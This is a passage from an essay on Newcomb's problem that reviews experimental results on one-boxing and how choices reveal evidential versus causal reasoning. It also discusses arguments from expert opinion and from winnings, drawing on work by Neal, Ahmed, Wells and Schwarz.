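Naito and Shirado's comparisons are the most reliable of these results because Naito and Shirado assigned participants at random. They found that telling people a predictor has already forecast their choice makes more of them take one box.

Greene and colleagues did not randomly assign people to their two experiments, and they changed the vignette, the questions and the platform together. Their results show that small changes can reverse the majority, but not which change caused the reversal. To find out, researchers would have to vary the vignette and the questions separately on a single platform.

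Comparisons between research groups are even harder to interpret. One-boxing was less common in Naito and Shirado's AI groups than in Shafir and Tversky's study, but Naito and Shirado's participants played for dollars instead of points, weren't told how accurate the predictor was, and stood to gain three times the sure amount instead of twelve and a half times. Any of these could explain the difference. None of the studies in the table combined real money with a predictor that made real predictions.

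| Study | People | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to Gardner, 1973–74 | 652 readers | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| PhilPapers survey, 2009 | 931 philosophers | 21% | 31% |
| PhilPapers survey, 2009 | 31 decision theorists | 26% | 61% |
| Less Wrong survey, 2012 | 1,183 forum readers | 61% | 7% |
| *Guardian* poll, 2016 | 31,854 votes | 53.5% | 46.5% |
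| PhilPapers survey, 2020 | 1,071 philosophers | 31% | 39% |
| PhilPapers survey, 2020 | 48 decision theorists | 21% | 73% |
| Greene and colleagues, first experiment | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Greene and colleagues, second experiment | 92 | 34% | 66% |
| Naito and Shirado, first study, AI predictor | 100 | 41% | 59% |
| Naito and Shirado, first study, random wheel | 100 | 26% | 74% |
| Naito and Shirado, second study, AI predictor | 301 | 42–45% | 55–58% |
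| Naito and Shirado, second study, random generator | 300 | 15% | 85% |

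## Can a choice of boxes show how a person reasons?

The shares of one-boxers and two-boxers do not show how many people reason evidentially and how many causally, because people who reason either way can take one box or both.

### Other reasons to take one box

A causal reasoner who believes in backward causation thinks that taking one box helps to put the million in it, so for her one-boxing has the higher causal expected utility.

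Huw Price and Yang Liu think that this belief is correct. Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, that they hold that facts about causes rest on facts about rational choice. Roughly, C causes E if it would be rational to do C when E was all you wanted. If taking one box is a good way to get the million, it counts as a cause of the million, even though the money was put in the box before the choice. On their view, the two theories lead to the same choice of boxes, so a one-boxer may be following either.

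A causal reasoner might also take one box because she thinks she could be a simulation run by the predictor. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating her thoughts in detail. If a good enough simulation of a mind is conscious, she can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that she is the simulation, and she cares how much the real person wins. Taking one box then costs her less than $1,000 and has a 1% chance of causing the real person to win $1 million, which is worth $10,000 to her. Probably few experimental subjects think of this, although a machine with two million correct forecasts could well prompt them to.

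Commitment may be a more common motive for taking one box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes teaching the puzzle to undergraduates and finding that few of the one-boxers reasoned evidentially. Instead, they argued that being committed to one box makes the predictor likely to put the million in it. After some discussion, many agreed that the same argument supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent.

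In the transparent version, evidential theory recommends taking both boxes, the opposite of its advice in the opaque version, because your choice no longer gives you evidence about the contents. If you can see the million, its probability is 1 whatever you choose, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If you can see that the box is empty, the values are $0 and $1,000. A student who would still take only one box is therefore not maximising evidential expected utility, although she makes the same choice as someone who is when the box is opaque.

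Schwarz gives no count, and students who accept a teacher's point about where their argument leads might not act on it when a million dollars is at stake. The argument is also strongest, as causal theorists accept, for someone who can commit herself before the forecast is made. But experimental subjects usually hear about the forecast too late to influence it.

*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* raises the possibility that some people take one box because they can't decide between the theories. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, taking one box has $799,000 more evidential utility, and taking both has $1,000 more causal utility. If you weight these amounts by your confidence in each theory, taking one box comes out ahead if you give evidential theory more than one chance in 800, so someone who hedges this way could take one box while being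 almost certain that causal theory is right.

Some philosophical arguments for taking one box use neither kind of utility. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher’s paradox*, argue that a rational person's attitudes should be coherent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even after the ball has gone.

### When evidential reasoners take both

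Suppose that 90% of people take one box, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing every time without studying anyone. It is right 90% of the time, and an experimenter could truthfully advertise that figure. But every opaque box holds the million. Out of 1,000 people, 900 leave with $1,000,000 and 100 leave with $1,001,000. If you know how the predictor works, your choice is no evidence about the box:

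P(million | one box) = P(million | two boxes) = 1

So V(one box) = $1,000,000 and V(two boxes) = $1,001,000. The causal values match these, and both theories favour taking both boxes. The predictor is 90% accurate overall, but it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. To exclude such cases, Neal requires a predictor in Newcomb's problem to be equally accurate about both groups.

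The result also depends on what you know. Neal describes a predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone, but does not tell you which. You know only that either 90% of people take one box, in which case every opaque box is full, or 90% take both, in which case every one is empty. You think these equally likely, and you consider yourself typical. Taking one box is now evidence that you belong to a population of one-boxers:

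P(million | one box) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The evidential values are again $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Two evidential reasoners facing identical full boxes could therefore choose differently, because only one of them knew which forecast the predictor always makes.

In a story by Viger and colleagues, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, then correctly predicts that she will take both boxes. She looks foolish in the story, but Neal defends her. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Evidential theory then also favours taking both boxes. According to Gallow, José Luis Bermúdez thinks that realistic cases are generally like this, in that you can learn everything there is to know about the prediction before you decide,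 and your choice gives you no further evidence about it.

### What Shafir and Tversky's subjects may have believed

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, suggested in 2014 that something similar happened in Shafir and Tversky's experiment. Neal reports that Ahmed thought the subjects believed the program worked by identifying what caused their initial inclinations. If so, the tickle defence applies, with a first inclination in place of the desire to smoke, and evidential theory, like causal theory, favours taking both boxes.

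Ahmed concluded that Shafir and Tversky's experiment was not a genuine Newcomb problem. If he is right, the majority who took one box went against both causal and evidential decision theory, which makes Shafir and Tversky's own explanation, quasi-magical thinking, more plausible.

Neal sees little reason to think that the subjects believed the program used only their first inclinations. They were told in the instructions that it had analysed their preferences throughout the session, which included several dozen earlier questions. But this may have given them another kind of advance evidence, since a subject who remembered cooperating in one prisoner's dilemma after another could have guessed what the program would predict.

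Neal has other objections to the experiment, though not all of them affect what the choices can show. The program didn't exist, but subjects who believed in it had the same reasons for their choices as if it had existed. Its advertised accuracy differed for one-boxers and two-boxers, which Neal considers minor. The small stakes matter more, because subjects choosing over about a dollar may have cared about something other than the payoff. The session took about 40 minutes, which left little time to think about the last question. It is also unclear whether subjects thought the advertised accuracy applied to them personally.

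Shafir and Tversky could perhaps have used a real program. They found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, which would be accurate enough for evidential theory to favour one box. But they chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate with new ones.

### Telling the reasoners apart

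A researcher can learn more by giving people several problems and comparing their answers. Besides the opaque and transparent boxes, she could use a medical version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Chocolate ice cream after all* quotes. In it, chewing gum leaves you better off whether or not you have a gene linked to throat abscesses. Choosing to chew is evidence that you have the gene, but cannot affect whether you do. Gum suits an experiment better than cigarettes because subjects know that smoking causes cancer.

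| Type of reasoner | Opaque box | Transparent boxes, million visible | Chewing gum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, and treats the choice as news | One box | Both | Abstains |
| Evidential, but already has the news from her own inclinations | Both | Both | Chews |
| Causal | Both | Both | Chews |
| Causal, but thinks her choice affects the forecast | One box | Both | Chews |
| Committed to one-boxing | One box | One box | Chews |
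| Quasi-magical | One box | Both | Abstains |
| Does not want to seem greedy | One box | One box | Chews |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. Someone who thinks her choice affects the forecast might also think that chewing affects the gene, and would then abstain. The row for quasi-magical thinking depends on the assumption that people stop acting as if they could influence a fact once they can see it. Shafir and Tversky's results for the prisoner's dilemma suggest that they do.

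Even if every entry is right, the seven types produce only four patterns of choice, so three pairs of types can't be told apart by their choices. For example, people committed to one-boxing make the same choices as people who don't want to seem greedy. A version with no predictor would distinguish them, because commitment gains nothing without a forecast.

A causal reasoner makes the same choice as an evidential reasoner who already knows her own inclinations. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to ask each subject how likely the million is if she takes one box and how likely it is if she takes both. If she gives the same answer to each question, both theories recommend the same choice, and the researcher cannot tell from her choice which one she follows. Naito and Shirado asked their participants for only one of these probabilities, the one for the choice they had just made.

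The researcher could separate evidential from quasi-magical reasoners by varying the payoffs. Suppose the predictor is right 65% of the time about each group. An evidential maximiser should take one box when the visible prize is $1,000, but both when it is $500,000, because taking one box is then better only if the predictor's accuracy is above 75%. Quasi-magical thinking implies no such threshold, though a larger prize might still tempt a quasi-magical thinker to take both boxes. A switch would therefore be good evidence of evidential reasoning only if it came at roughly the right accuracy.

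Experimenters could also let subjects pay not to look inside the opaque box. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells works out what an evidential reasoner would do. Such a reasoner knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that this would be bad news about the contents. With a 90% accurate predictor, she should pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. A causal reasoner would look and take both boxes, while someone committed to one-boxing would look and take one. The offer therefore distinguishes three types that a single choice can't, provided subjects can foresee what they would do after looking.

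Researchers still need to ask people what they believe. A comprehension question about payoffs does not show whether someone believes in backward causation, so it would be better to ask whether the opaque box would have held something different if she had chosen differently. Asking for reasons, as Anand did, would also help. But asking before the choice may change it, and asking afterwards may prompt an excuse, so the researcher should randomise the order.

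The other two versions also have difficulties. In the transparent version, the researcher must show people the contents before asking them to choose. If she instead asks in advance what they would do on seeing the million, an evidential reasoner may sensibly hope to be someone who would take one box, and so give that answer. Also, no forecast could be right about people who would take both boxes if they saw the million, but only the box meant for it if they saw that it was empty.

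The medical version is open to the tickle defence, since a craving for gum may reveal the gene before a person chooses. Neal avoids this in the smoking case by imagining that everyone wants to smoke and knows the same facts. Wanting to smoke is then no evidence of the common cause, which must work through how people make decisions. He admits that the story is implausible, and subjects might find it hard to follow.

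### Does popularity or success support a theory?

The majorities found in experiments so far have been fragile. When Greene and colleagues changed a few details of their study, most people went from refusing the thousand to taking it, and the two majorities cannot both have been right about what is essentially the same problem. This weakens the argument that evidential theory would gain support if a better experiment found that most people reason evidentially, even though decision theorists often appeal to intuitions about cases.

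A causal decision theorist could reply that the second majority deserves more weight because, as *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* argues, the second experiment did more to rule out backward causation. This is a fair point in favour of two-boxing, but it gives less support to causal decision theory, because few of those two-boxers drew Joyce's distinction between good news and effective action. Even unanimity might not settle the matter. Neal knows of nobody who disputes that a person should smoke if she enjoys it and a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and each side can explain why she should.

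Expert opinion seems a better guide, because specialists in decision theory know the arguments and are unlikely to misunderstand the problem. Most of them take both boxes, which is some evidence for causal theory for someone who can't assess the arguments. That evidence is weaker if self-selection or their teachers' influence, rather than the arguments, explains their view. It also depends on which experts you ask. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, notes that many people in fields related to artificial intelligence think it rational to take one box even when both are transparent, a view that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls "insane".

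A person might use expert opinion to set her own confidence in the theories. Only a minority of specialists take one box, but if she gives evidential theory that share of her confidence, she is still far above the one chance in 800 at which hedging favours one box. A causal theorist will object that the hedge treats $799,000 of evidential utility as really at stake, which causal theory denies.

The argument from one-boxers' higher winnings, known as "Why ain'cha rich?", does not depend on anyone's opinion. In one version, the premise is that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected return. Wells answers that "expected return" means evidential expected utility, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. He thinks it works better as the claim that the best explanation for one-boxers being richer is that they choose rationally.

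Wells offers a different explanation. In a case he calls Bluecomb, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue gets rich while leaving $1,000 behind each time, and Green stays poor even though he could not have done better with the boxes he had. If Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan to look for a feature that one-boxers tend to have, then people with the feature usually have a million in front of them and people without it don't. The difference in wealth therefore comes from unequal opportunities.

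Wells accepts winnings as evidence of how well people choose in some cases. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and you can take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. People who pay lose an average of $2,000, while those who take it free gain an average of $1,000. Everyone has the same opportunities, so the difference shows who is choosing badly.

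An evidential theorist can object that eye colour is a poor comparison. You know your eye colour before you choose, so evidential theory also recommends both boxes in Bluecomb, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, you learn about the brain feature by choosing. This explains why the theorist treats the two cases differently, but she still has to show that two-boxers had a real chance of getting the million.

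Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that in one version of Newcomb's problem the person choosing can get the million. Jones can press button M, which does nothing, or button O, which pays him $1,000. A chip in his brain can detect a pattern that must occur shortly before he chooses M. If it does, a man called Black resets the machine so that either button also pays $1 million. Pressing M is one-boxing and pressing O is two-boxing. Nobody prevents Jones from pressing M, but Black has made sure that he can't press it without getting the million. So if Jones can press M, it seems that he can get the million.

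The argument relies on a premise from the debate about free will, that a person like Black can take away an opportunity by standing ready to intervene, even if he never does. Ahmed concludes only that anyone who accepts this premise must give up the reply about unequal opportunities. A causal theorist can reject it. She can also point out that if Jones pressed O and the pattern never occurred, the machine as it stood would have paid him nothing for pressing M.

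Wells then argues against evidential theory by comparing winnings. He adds a predictor to the coin-toss case. It forecasts whether you will pay for the box, and it controls a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that you will take it free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the forecast is that you will pay. Otherwise, a second coin toss determines whether it is on. You can look at the light, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

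If the predictor is perfect, the evidential sums are:

| | Pay for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential reasoner who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box free, losing an average of $1,000. A causal reasoner looks, takes the box free and gains an average of $1,000. A fair coin determined the box's contents for both, so unequal opportunities can't explain the difference this time. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends evidential theory by arguing that Wells's example could be any of four decision problems, and that evidential reasoners do at least as well as causal ones in all four.

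Greene, who also co-wrote the game-show study, thinks that even if winnings matter, they don't vindicate evidential theory. When the boxes are transparent, evidential and causal reasoners both take both boxes, and both tend to win little. He compares the dispute to a choice of what to vary in an experiment. If you vary the act and keep the prediction fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If you vary the theory that people follow, and let the predictor respond to it, people whose theory recommends one box earn far more. The second comparison favours a theory that recommends one box whether or not the boxes are transparent, which evidential theory doesn't do.

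Schwarz objects that such a theory wins only if the world contains the right problems. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts the million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes in the original problem, and leaves it empty if you would take only one. Everyone should now take both boxes, but people who would one-box in the original get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. A reader replied that people whom others can trust often do better in everyday life, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz granted that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money or time in prison, but pointed out that they also care about integrity, reputation and each other.
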